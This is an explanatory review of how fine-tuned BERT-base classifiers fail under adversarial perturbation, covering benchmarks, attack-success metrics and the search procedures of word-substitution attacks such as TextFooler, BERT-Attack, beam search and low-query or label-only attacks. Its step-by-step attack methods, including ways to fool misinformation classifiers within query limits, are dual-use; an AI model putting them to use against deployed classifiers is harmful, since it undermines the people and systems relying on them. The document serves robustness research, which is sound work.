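# How robust fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers are to adversarial perturbation, from sentiment to logical reasoning

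## The classifier, the four benchmarks and the measures of failure

BERT-base is a language model with 110 million parameters that Google released in October 2018. It turns a passage into vectors of numbers, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. After further training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, it can use those vectors to classify a film review as positive or negative, or to pick one answer out of four. BERT-base is much smaller than the chat models of 2026, but researchers still use it widely, and there are many published measurements of it.

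An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a classifier err. Most work on BERT-base changes the input, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym, but some leaves the words unchanged and perturbs the model's internal computation. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and its robustness is the extent to which its correct answers stay correct under perturbation. Published failure rates for BERT-base range from a few per cent to 100%, and interpreting them requires knowing what the classifier computes, what the test items look like and what the percentages measure.

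### From text to class scores

BERT splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Common words have their own entries. Rarer words are split into several pieces, so "embeddings" becomes em, ##bed, ##ding and ##s, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. A misspelling can therefore change the token sequence much more than it changes the word's appearance. A classification marker goes in front of every input, and a separator marker goes between the two texts when the task involves a pair, such as a passage and an answer. Each token then gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors for the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text.

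These vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer every token's vector first takes in information from the other tokens, by a mechanism called self-attention, and then goes through a small feed-forward network that handles each position separately. Self-attention comes from the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. (This query has nothing to do with the queries of an attack, which come up below.) The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how relevant the second token is to the first. A softmax, which exponentiates a row of scores and divides each by their sum, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values under those weights. With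 the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key vector. The division keeps the scores in a usable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients almost vanish.

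Each layer of BERT-base runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned projections from 768 numbers down to 64, and the layer joins the 12 results. With 12 layers, one input produces 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices. For an input of n tokens, each matrix has n × n cells. Each cell is an attention unit, which sets how much one token draws on another. A 25-token sentence has 625 units per matrix and 90,000 across all the matrices, while a 125-token passage has 2.25 million in total.

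An attention mask is a table of the units to switch off. It enters before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M) V

where M holds 0 for a unit that stays on and minus infinity for a unit that goes off. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the unit's weight is zero. Vaswani and colleagues used masks to stop a translation model from drawing on words it had yet to produce. BERT has no need of that, since its tokens may draw on both sides, and in ordinary use its masks only hide padding, the filler that brings short texts in a batch to a common length.

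Because the mask is applied before the softmax, masking a unit redistributes its weight among the units that remain in the row. Suppose that in some head, ignoring the other tokens, the word "experience" has a score of 2 against "inconsistent", 1 against "emotional" and 0 against "wildly". The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first unit raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this masking into an attack in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*.

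After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the classification marker's final vector, C, which by then depends on the entire input. A weight matrix W, with one row of 768 numbers for each class, turns C into the class scores CWᵀ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

### Fine-tuning, and how the model answers a multiple-choice question

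BERT is first pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. It learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens, most of which are hidden, and to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the source. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights, adds W with random initial values, and adjusts everything together on the labelled examples of one task. For two classes, W adds 1,536 numbers to BERT's 110 million. For sentence classification, Devlin and colleagues went over the training data three times, and none of their fine-tuning runs needed more than an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU. Each run has its own random start and order of examples, so two laboratories that each fine-tune BERT-base on SST-2 will attack different sets of weights.

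Multiple choice needs a different output layer because an option's letter has no consistent meaning across questions, so training could not produce a useful row of W for each letter. Devlin and colleagues instead pair the passage with each option and run the model once per pair. Each pair's score is the dot product of its vector C with a single learned vector of 768 numbers, which is the same for every option. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest-scoring option is the model's answer.

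The model scores each option without access to the others and combines the scores only in the final softmax. It therefore cannot compare two answers directly, as a person sitting an exam would. An attacker who edits the passage changes every input, while an edit to one option changes only that option's input and leaves the other scores unchanged.

### Four benchmarks

SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews. For example, "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" is labelled negative. Random guessing would get 50% accuracy, and Devlin and colleagues reported 93.5% for BERT-base on the test set. The model often relies on one or two words to classify an item.

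Each HellaSwag item describes the start of a scene, and the classifier must choose which of four endings comes next. In one item, a woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that keeps running around to avoid a bath. The possible endings are that she rinses the bucket and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, gets the dog wet and it runs off again, or climbs into a bathtub with it. The third is correct. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took 70,000 such openings from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and used a language model to write the wrong endings. They then trained a larger version of BERT to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings it spotted easily with harder ones, and repeated the cycle. Human workers removed wrong endings that sounded realistic. People score 95.6% on the resulting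 dataset, while BERT-base scores 40.5% on the test set, where chance is 25%. BERT-base's low score is partly a result of this design, because the wrong endings were selected to be hard for a larger version of the same model to detect.

Zellers and colleagues call the HellaSwag task commonsense natural language inference, and Liong and colleagues also classify it as natural language inference. The term usually means judging whether one sentence follows from another, so readers comparing robustness figures for "inference" need to check which dataset each figure comes from.

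*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) tests understanding of conversations with 10,197 questions about 6,444 dialogues, collected from English exams for Chinese learners. Each question has three options. In one dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and a man replies that his birthday is in two days. The question asks for the date of his birthday and offers 25, 26 and 27 December. A reader must know that Christmas is on 25 December, infer that today is the 24th, and add two days to get the 26th. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the questions, like this one, require information from more than one sentence, and that 34% require commonsense knowledge from outside the dialogue. They estimate the ceiling on human accuracy at 98.6%.

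*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions, most of them from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. It is the hardest of the four benchmarks for people, and a small group of graduate students averaged 63%. In one passage, headlights are optional in good visibility, and drivers who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only when visibility is poor. Yet laws that make headlights compulsory at all times do not reduce collisions. The task is to choose which of four options resolves the discrepancy. The right option is that only very careful drivers switch their lights on when no law requires it, so the lights are a sign of careful driving and not its cause. One of the wrong options is that such a law is not especially difficult to enforce.

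BERT-base's score on ReClor overstates its ability to reason logically. It got 54.6% on the validation set with the passage, question and answer options, and averaged 47.2% with the options alone. Exam writers tend to word right and wrong answers differently (right answers are slightly longer, for example), and the model picks up on these differences. Yu and colleagues therefore split the 1,000 test questions by whether some model could consistently answer them from the options alone. With the full input, BERT-base got 71.6% on the 440 questions that could be answered this way and 28.2%, barely above chance, on the other 560.

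Liong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on each of the four benchmarks, then attacked the resulting classifiers. The classifiers' accuracies before the attacks are below, with the length of the inputs.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance | Clean accuracy, BERT-base | Mean input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of a film review | 2 | 50% | 93.9% | 25.2 |
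| HellaSwag | most plausible continuation | 4 | 25% | 39.6% | 86.7 |
| DREAM | question about a dialogue | 3 | 33.3% | 64.7% | 75.3 |
| ReClor | logical reasoning about a passage | 4 | 25% | 51.8% | 125.1 |

These accuracies are on development sets, the held-out items that researchers consult while they tune a model, so they can overstate how well the model performs on new data. Yu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 54.6% on ReClor's 500 validation questions but 47.3% on its test set. Liong and colleagues also cut every input at 128 tokens. The ReClor inputs averaged 125.1 tokens after this cut, which implies that many lost part of their text. Because nearly every sentence in a ReClor passage bears on the answer, some questions may have become unanswerable before any attack began.

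### Counting failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test items that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test items that it still labels correctly under attack, so items it got wrong before the attack also count as errors. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly labeled items that the attack turns into errors. Attack programs skip the other items because the classifier already gets them wrong.

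Take 500 four-option questions, of which a classifier gets 260 right. An attacker works through those 260 and overturns 182. Clean accuracy is 260/500, or 52%. The attack success rate is 182/260, or 70%. There remain 78 right answers, so robust accuracy is 78/500, or 15.6%. The three figures hang together:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Any two of them determine the third, so a reader can quickly check a results table if all three come from the same items.

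The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, give two formulas for the rate, one that divides by the whole test set and one that divides by the items classified correctly before the attack. In their run on BERT-base, the classifier got 48 of 100 items right and the attack made it misclassify 45 of those, so the first formula gives 45% and the second 93.75%. They report the second, which is the usual convention.

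All of these measures treat an answer as simply right or wrong. The margin is a finer measure, the gap between the classifier's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. Suppose the correct ending, in which the wet dog runs off, scores 2.0, while the rinsed bucket scores 1.2, the bathtub 0.2 and the hose −0.3. The margin is 0.8. An attack that raises the bucket's score to 1.9 cuts the margin to 0.1 but still counts as a failed attack. Raising the score by another 0.2 makes the margin −0.1, and the attack succeeds. The margin can also be calculated from probabilities. Before the attack, these are 58% for the correct ending and 26% for the bucket, a gap of 32 points. Any report of a margin should state which scale it uses, because the two are not interchangeable.

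A success rate also means little without the attacker's budget, which is usually counted in queries. A query is one run of the victim model on a candidate input or mask. On a four-option question, each query takes four passes through the network, one for each option. An attacker with 200 queries per item will nearly always do better than the same attacker with 20.

### When clean accuracy is low

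A success rate covers only the items that the classifier got right before the attack. If there are few such items, or if the classifier got them right by luck, both high and low rates are hard to interpret.

In September 2025, Gidatkar and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack, a program that replaces words, had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT, and interpreted this as complete resilience. The test had 20 items and the classifier's clean accuracy was 35%, so the attack could be tested only on the seven items the classifier got right. Seven failures are weak evidence of resilience, because an attack that succeeds 35% of the time would fail on all seven about once in twenty tests. The paper's summary table gives the clean accuracy as 20%, which would leave only four items.

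More items alone would not have settled the matter. If a classifier gives the same answer for every input, and that answer is correct for 35% of the items, its clean accuracy is 35%. No edit to the text can change its output, so every attack has a success rate of 0%, even though the classifier is useless. The published figures do not rule out that the RoBERTa run behaved in a similar way.

In the same paper, BERT-base gets 48% accuracy on SST-2, where random guessing gets 50% and a properly fine-tuned BERT-base gets about 93%. Most likely, the output layer was never trained, since the paper lists the plain pretrained model among those it used and the entries of W start out random. If so, TextFooler, another word-replacing program, achieved its 93.75% success rate against a classifier no more accurate than chance, which is poor evidence about any classifier that someone would deploy.

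Even with a sound set-up, a hard task causes a milder form of the same problem, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If a classifier either knew an answer or guessed uniformly among the options, Liong and colleagues' clean accuracies would imply that lucky guesses made up about 6% of the right answers on SST-2, 27% on DREAM, 31% on ReClor and 51% on HellaSwag. This model is crude, since real classifiers do not guess uniformly, as the answer-only result on ReClor shows, so the percentages are only rough estimates. But a lucky answer probably has a thin margin, and an attack can overturn it without defeating anything the classifier had learned.

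Robust accuracy can fall below chance, so a score of 25% on a four-option task does not mean that the attack has done all the damage it could. The attacker gets many tries at each item and needs only one to work, so even random changes can push robust accuracy far below 25% if the classifier's margins are small and the attack budget is large. A fair baseline for an attack is therefore the same number of random changes to the same items.

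## Attacking sentiment and sentence-pair classifiers by replacing words

Word-replacement attacks change a few words of the input, with the aim of making the classifier mislabel text that a person would still label as before. A review with 20 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. That is far too many to try, so an attack needs a way to choose which words to change and what to replace them with.

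Researchers have tried these attacks mostly on sentiment classification and standard natural language inference. The sentiment datasets are MR, which has single sentences from film reviews and later became the basis for SST-2; IMDB, which has whole film reviews averaging 215 words; and Yelp, which has customer reviews of businesses. In natural language inference, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI draws its pairs from image captions. MultiNLI draws on speech, fiction and government reports, and its "matched" test items come from the same genres as its training data. BERT-base reads both sentences as one input and scores each of the three labels.

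### How TextFooler searches

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that researchers still use as the standard comparison. The attacker can submit any text and see the classifier's probability for each label, but cannot read its weights or gradients.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn and runs the classifier on what remains. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is then

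I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If deleting a word w changes the predicted label to another label Z, the program adds the rise in Z's probability, F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X), to the word's score, which moves such words to the top of the ranking. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Next, TextFooler looks for substitutes for the top word among its nearest neighbors in a table of word vectors, taking up to 50 whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad", since the two appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates of the wrong grammatical type. The program then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using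 the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates below a similarity threshold. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used this last check and with "diction" when it didn't. The check weakens the attack on MR, where BERT-base's accuracy falls to 11.5% with it and 6.2% without it.

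The program runs the classifier on every remaining candidate. If any flip the label, it keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it substitutes the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, if any lowers it, and goes on to the next word in the ranking. It never returns to a word it has already changed. The attack fails if the program reaches the end of the list without flipping the label.

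### One review, worked through

In this example, which uses invented scores, the classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the cast is charming" a 0.91 probability of being positive, the correct label. Deleting one word at a time gives the following results, which omit "the" and "is" because they barely affect the score.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
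| charming | 0.22 | 1.38 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| cast | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.06 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so its importance includes both a fall of 0.69 for "positive" and a rise of 0.69 for "negative". The word "but" comes next, and the program excludes it because it is a stop word.

For "charming", suppose the vector table lists "delightful", "lovely", "cute", "glamorous", "seductive" and "charm". The tagger removes "charm", a noun, and the sentence comparison removes "seductive". The classifier gives the four remaining versions probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.62 of being positive. None is below 0.5, so the program substitutes "glamorous", which has the lowest probability, and moves on to "cast". Replacing "cast" with "players" lowers the probability to 0.55, with "casting" to 0.47 and with "troupe" to 0.41. Both "casting" and "troupe"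 flip the label. The program chooses "casting" because that sentence is closer to the original, although "troupe" lowers the probability further. The classifier labels the resulting sentence, "The plot is thin but the casting is glamorous", as negative.

The attack took 17 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions (including stop words), four for "charming" and three for "cast". Real attacks take more queries because their candidate lists are longer. On MR, where sentences average 20 words, TextFooler needed 166 queries per item.

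### BERT's own predictions as substitutes

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept this two-stage design but replaced the synonym table with a second copy of BERT. BERT is pretrained to predict missing words from context, so it can suggest words that fit a particular sentence, whereas a synonym table gives the same list wherever a word appears.

BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it, and measures the drop in the raw class score instead of the probability. To find substitutes, it runs the pretrained BERT once over the unmasked sentence and takes the most likely words at each position. Leaving the words unmasked keeps the suggestions closer to the original. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". It also saves time, since one run supplies candidates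 for every position.

Replacing a rare word takes an extra step because BERT splits it into pieces. The program combines the top candidates for each piece, which gives Kᵗ combinations for t pieces with K candidates each. It keeps the combinations to which BERT assigns the highest probability. When Li and colleagues did not replace split words, BERT-base's accuracy under attack on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

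The words BERT predicts from context are not always synonyms of the words they replace. It may well suggest both "terrible" and "charming" to complete "The cast is", because both are fluent. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack therefore removes antonyms with a dictionary, but other words with different meanings remain. In the review above, BERT might suggest "decent" for "charming", and if that took the probability to 0.46, the attack would succeed after one replacement. A good synonym table would probably not offer "decent", which is fainter praise. This wider choice of words probably helps explain why BERT-Attack needs to replace so few, and it is also one reason to doubt that its altered texts always keep their meaning. Some of its successful replacements are closer synonyms. In one long negative IMDB review, changing "story" to "plot" was enough to make the classifier call it positive.

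### Accuracy before and after

Both groups attacked 1,000 test items per dataset. In the table, "left" is BERT-base's accuracy under attack. The share of words changed and the number of queries are averages per item. For the sentence-pair tasks, the table shows which sentence the attacker edited.

| Dataset and part edited | Clean accuracy | TextFooler: left | Words changed | Queries | BERT-Attack: left | Words changed | Queries |
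|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | not tested | – | – |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| SNLI, premise | 89.4% | 20.8% | 33.4% | 142 | 16.1% | 9.3% | 30 |
| MultiNLI matched, hypothesis | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |
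| MultiNLI matched, premise | 85.1% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 152 | 11.9% | 7.9% | 44 |

The premise rows come from Li and colleagues, who ran both programs. Their Yelp figures differ slightly from those of Jin and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 95.6% and 743 queries for TextFooler instead of 827.

TextFooler's attack success rate, the share of correct predictions it overturns, is 87% on MR, 85% on IMDB, 93% on Yelp and 96% on SNLI when it changes the hypothesis. BERT-Attack changed fewer words and used fewer queries than TextFooler in every case where both were run. The difference is largest on long texts. TextFooler changes about 21 words in an average Yelp review, and BERT-Attack changes about six.

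BERT-base did better than the older networks that Jin and colleagues attacked in the same way, but not by enough to matter much in practice. On MR, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network to 2.8% and a recurrent one to 3.1%, compared with 11.5% for BERT-base. On IMDB, it reduced the two older networks to 0.0% and 0.3%. A larger BERT does not help much either. BERT-Attack reduced the accuracy of BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, to 12.4% on IMDB, 8.2% on Yelp and 13.2% on MultiNLI.

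Ranking the words by importance makes the attacks much more effective. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random but still picked the best substitute for each, changing the same share of words, BERT-base kept 68.3% accuracy on MR and 59.2% on SNLI. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect on MultiNLI hypotheses, where accuracy fell to 7.9% with the proper ranking, 20.2% with a random order, and 27.2% when BERT-Attack started from the least important words. The two results are compatible because BERT-Attack could make up for a poor order by changing more words (12.2% in random order and 15.0% in reverse order, instead of 8.8%), while Jin and colleagues held the share fixed.

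### The premise and the hypothesis

On SNLI, TextFooler reduces BERT-base's accuracy to 4.0% when it edits the hypothesis but only to 20.8% when it edits the premise, even though it changes more words in the premise. A hypothesis averages eight words and a premise 18, so the percentages in the table work out to about one and a half words changed per hypothesis and six per premise.

A likely reason is that a hypothesis makes one short claim, so almost every content word in it matters to the label, whereas a premise contains details irrelevant to the hypothesis. For example, one premise describes two small boys in blue soccer uniforms washing their hands on wooden steps, and the hypothesis is that the boys are in band uniforms. Replacing "wooden" or "steps" with a synonym should not affect the answer. TextFooler fooled BERT on this pair by changing one word of the hypothesis, "uniforms", to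 "garment".

The gap is smaller for BERT-Attack, 7.4% against 16.1% on SNLI and 7.9% against 11.9% on matched MultiNLI. It does worse than TextFooler on SNLI hypotheses but better on premises. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that predictions from context are less reliable for very short sentences. In such cases, they propose adding ordinary synonyms to the candidates.

Robustness figures for sentence-pair tasks should therefore be reported with the sentence that the attacker edited. Most published SNLI and MultiNLI figures are for attacks on the hypothesis, which is the easier target. Which figures apply to a deployed classifier depends on which sentence an adversary could edit. If the premise is a trusted document and the user supplies the hypothesis, the lower accuracies from hypothesis attacks apply.

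### A search that keeps its options open

TextFooler and BERT-Attack make each replacement final before trying the next word, so they can miss a pair of changes that works only in combination. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partly altered texts at once. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier beam-search attack. At each step, the program takes the next word in the ranking, tries substitutes proposed by RoBERTa, and keeps the most damaging versions, between 10 and 60 when the victim is BERT. It can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. Once it has found five or ten versions that flip the label, it returns the one that a separate similarity model rates closest to the original.

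They tested the beam-search attack on five misinformation tasks, such as spotting propaganda in news articles and rumours in Twitter threads, rather than on sentiment or inference. Against BERT, it succeeded on 80% to 100% of items, depending on the task, compared with 44% to 96% for BERT-Attack. It needed an average of 1,373 to 10,619 queries per item, while BERT-Attack needed 80 to 774. Beam search thus finds successful attacks that a greedy search misses, but an attacker would have to query the classifier thousands of times about a single text.

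Many of these flips need very little editing. Fazla and colleagues' counts imply that about 2,350 of their 6,503 successful examples, or 36%, change a single word, across BERT and two other classifiers. One word is the most common number of changes, though it does not account for the majority of successes, contrary to what the paper says.

### Attacks with few queries

Thousands of queries are impractical against a service that charges for each request or blocks users who send hundreds of near-identical texts. Attackers have found several ways to use fewer queries, all of which replace them with other work.

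One approach is to learn in advance which substitutions fool the victim. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, which is also a BERT model. Training updates only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. The attacker replaces tokens at random positions in the training pairs, and its reward is the drop in the victim's probability for the correct label, so it gradually learns to favour the substitutions that hurt this victim most. To attack a new item, it ranks the tokens by the usual deletion or masking test, edits at most three of them, and tries up to 40 candidates at each position.

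When it edited only hypotheses, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and 0.9% on matched MultiNLI, using an average of 13 and 15 queries respectively. Both accuracies are lower than those TextFooler and BERT-Attack achieved, and it used about as many queries as BERT-Attack or fewer. But these counts exclude queries made during training, which Chen and colleagues justify by saying that they train against cheap, offline models. An attacker who can reach the victim only through a paid service would have to include those queries.

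The program is also less constrained, because its substitutes need not be words. In one example it changed the full stop after "people" to the letter "g", so the sentence ended in "peopleg", and BERT went from 92% confidence in entailment to 58% confidence in neutral. Without any training, the same program reduced accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and 3.0% on matched MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is already well below BERT-Attack's 7.9%, so much of the improvement there probably comes from the wider choice of substitutes. Training lowered accuracy by another two points.

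Chen and colleagues list BERT-Attack's result on SNLI as 5.73%, but Li and colleagues reported 7.4%. This looks like a copying error, since 5.73% is also the figure for the untrained attacker. Chen and colleagues also report that their attack changes 5.1% of the text on SNLI, against 12.4% for BERT-Attack. These two percentages do not measure the same thing. Changing one word of an eight-word hypothesis changes 12.5% of it, so the 5.1% must be a share of the premise and hypothesis together.

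An attacker can also save queries by searching on other models, but texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, it still classified 87.9% of them correctly. On SNLI, examples made against an older inference model lowered BERT's accuracy to 59.3%. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by attacking four stand-in models together. When BERT is the victim, the stand-ins are RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), a recurrent network and a convolutional one. The program repeats the attack under several weightings of the four, so that the resulting texts don't all exploit the same model. In each run it replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the originals that matter least, which corrects some of the mistakes in the initial ranking. To choose which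 texts to send, it swaps in further synonyms and checks that the stand-ins are still fooled, on the theory that a text that works only in one exact wording is unlikely to fool a different model. It sends the victim at most ten texts.

Within those ten queries, SEP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of MR items, 93.0% of Yelp items and 99.1% of IMDB items. Liu and colleagues gave TextFooler 100 queries, and it succeeded on 47.1%, 14.8% and 7.1%. Its IMDB success rate is far below the 85% implied by Jin and colleagues' results because of the query limit. An average IMDB review has 215 words, and TextFooler needs one query per word just to rank them, so it reaches the limit before replacing any words, except in short reviews. The comparison shows how well SEP-Attack does with few queries, but it is only weak evidence of how robust BERT is to TextFooler.

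Liu and colleagues' MR result is somewhat suspect because their models' clean accuracy is unusually high, which suggests that some test sentences may also have been in the training data. Their BERT scores 96.7%, where other groups get between 86% and 90%, and their convolutional network scores 94.6%, where Jin and colleagues' scored 78.0%. They also report two success rates for the same attack on Yelp, 93.0% in their main results and 99.1% in a later comparison.

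Some services return only the predicted label, without probabilities. Deleting words one at a time then gives an attacker little information for ranking them, because most single deletions leave the label unchanged. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small set of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. Their program fixes a set of words, blanks out others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. It starts with single words, keeps the best, and adds more until the label stays the same often enough. To save queries, it uses most of them on sets whose ranking is still uncertain. In the MR item "shaping one great character interaction throughline", fixing "great" alone did not preserve the label often enough, but fixing "great" and "character" together did. The program then replaces the words in the set with near-synonyms.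 Liang and colleagues set a limit of 100 queries in their main comparison. With a larger budget, hiding the probabilities gives little protection. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, four label-only attacks each reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.3% on SNLI and 2.9% on matched MultiNLI after 1,000 queries.

### Why random substitutions rarely work

It is odd that these classifiers can handle ordinary variation in wording if a few synonyms can change nearly all their answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by comparing substitutions found by search with random ones under the same rules. They allowed up to five synonyms for each word and changes to at most a quarter of the text.

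A careful search for word replacements changed BERT's label on 89.9% of 1,000 IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, replacing 4.5 words on average. The same study then drew 5,000 random versions of each of 1,000 test reviews, again replacing at most a quarter of the words, and measured the share that BERT still labelled correctly. With that many draws, the estimate for a review is within 2.5 percentage points of the true share at least 99.5% of the time. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT labelled more than nine in ten random versions correctly.

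Both results can hold because the number of versions is so large. If one in a thousand of the 3.7 quadrillion versions of a review with 20 replaceable words fooled the classifier, a search would have 3.7 trillion adversarial versions to find, but a writer who picked synonyms at random would hit one only once in a thousand attempts.

This is reassuring about users who mean no harm, but less so about an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose 95% of a review's random versions keep the correct label, which would put it in Yang and colleagues' robust majority. An attacker who submits 60 random versions still has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that flips the label, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. Some of the success of a search with hundreds of queries may therefore come simply from trying many versions.

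Yang and colleagues also exhaustively tested small changes to 200 test items per dataset, trying every possible substitution of one word, then two, and so on. Unlike a search, this cannot miss a substitution that flips the prediction. The table gives the share of items for which at least one substitution flipped BERT's prediction.

| Dataset | 1 word | Up to 2 words | Up to 3 words | Up to 4 words |
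|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| IMDB | 12.7% | 25.9% | 38.5% | not run |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 71.4% | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Replacing one word in the hypothesis with a synonym can change the classifier's prediction for most SNLI items, while the predictions for most IMDB reviews stay the same under any three synonym replacements. Proving this for the IMDB reviews took nearly two hours of computing per review, so the researchers did not go beyond three replacements.

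These guarantees hold only for the five synonyms on the list. When Yang and colleagues ran TextFooler under their own rules, it overturned 33.8% of BERT's correct answers on MR. It overturned 87% in Jin and colleagues' test, where it could choose from up to 50 candidates per word and change any share of the words. The two groups fine-tuned BERT separately, but the different substitution rules probably account for most of the gap.

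## Checking that an altered text is a fair test

An attack's success rate means little until someone has checked the altered texts. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier is right to change its answer. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) shows BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, changing "fine" to "bad" in an MR review that promises patient viewers they will "be rewarded with some fine acting". An attack program counts this as a success. TextFooler's version of the same sentence ends "you'll be recompense with some wondrous acting", which is still positive but reads unnaturally.

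### Four constraints

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the rules that attackers try to follow into four constraints. They illustrated each constraint with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The altered text means the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
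| Grammar | The changes add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| No suspicion | A reader would not guess that someone had altered the text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

TextFooler breaks several of these. It changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

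The meaning constraint is meant to keep the correct label the same, but it doesn't always do so. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Sentence-pair tasks are especially sensitive to small changes in meaning. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows from it. Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis would hardly matter in a film review, but here it changes the correct label to neutral, so a classifier that switches to neutral is right.

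### Thresholds that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to compare original and altered reviews with the differences highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and the pass mark was an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's reviews averaged 3.28. For half of these reviews, LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Workers could also tell altered MR sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

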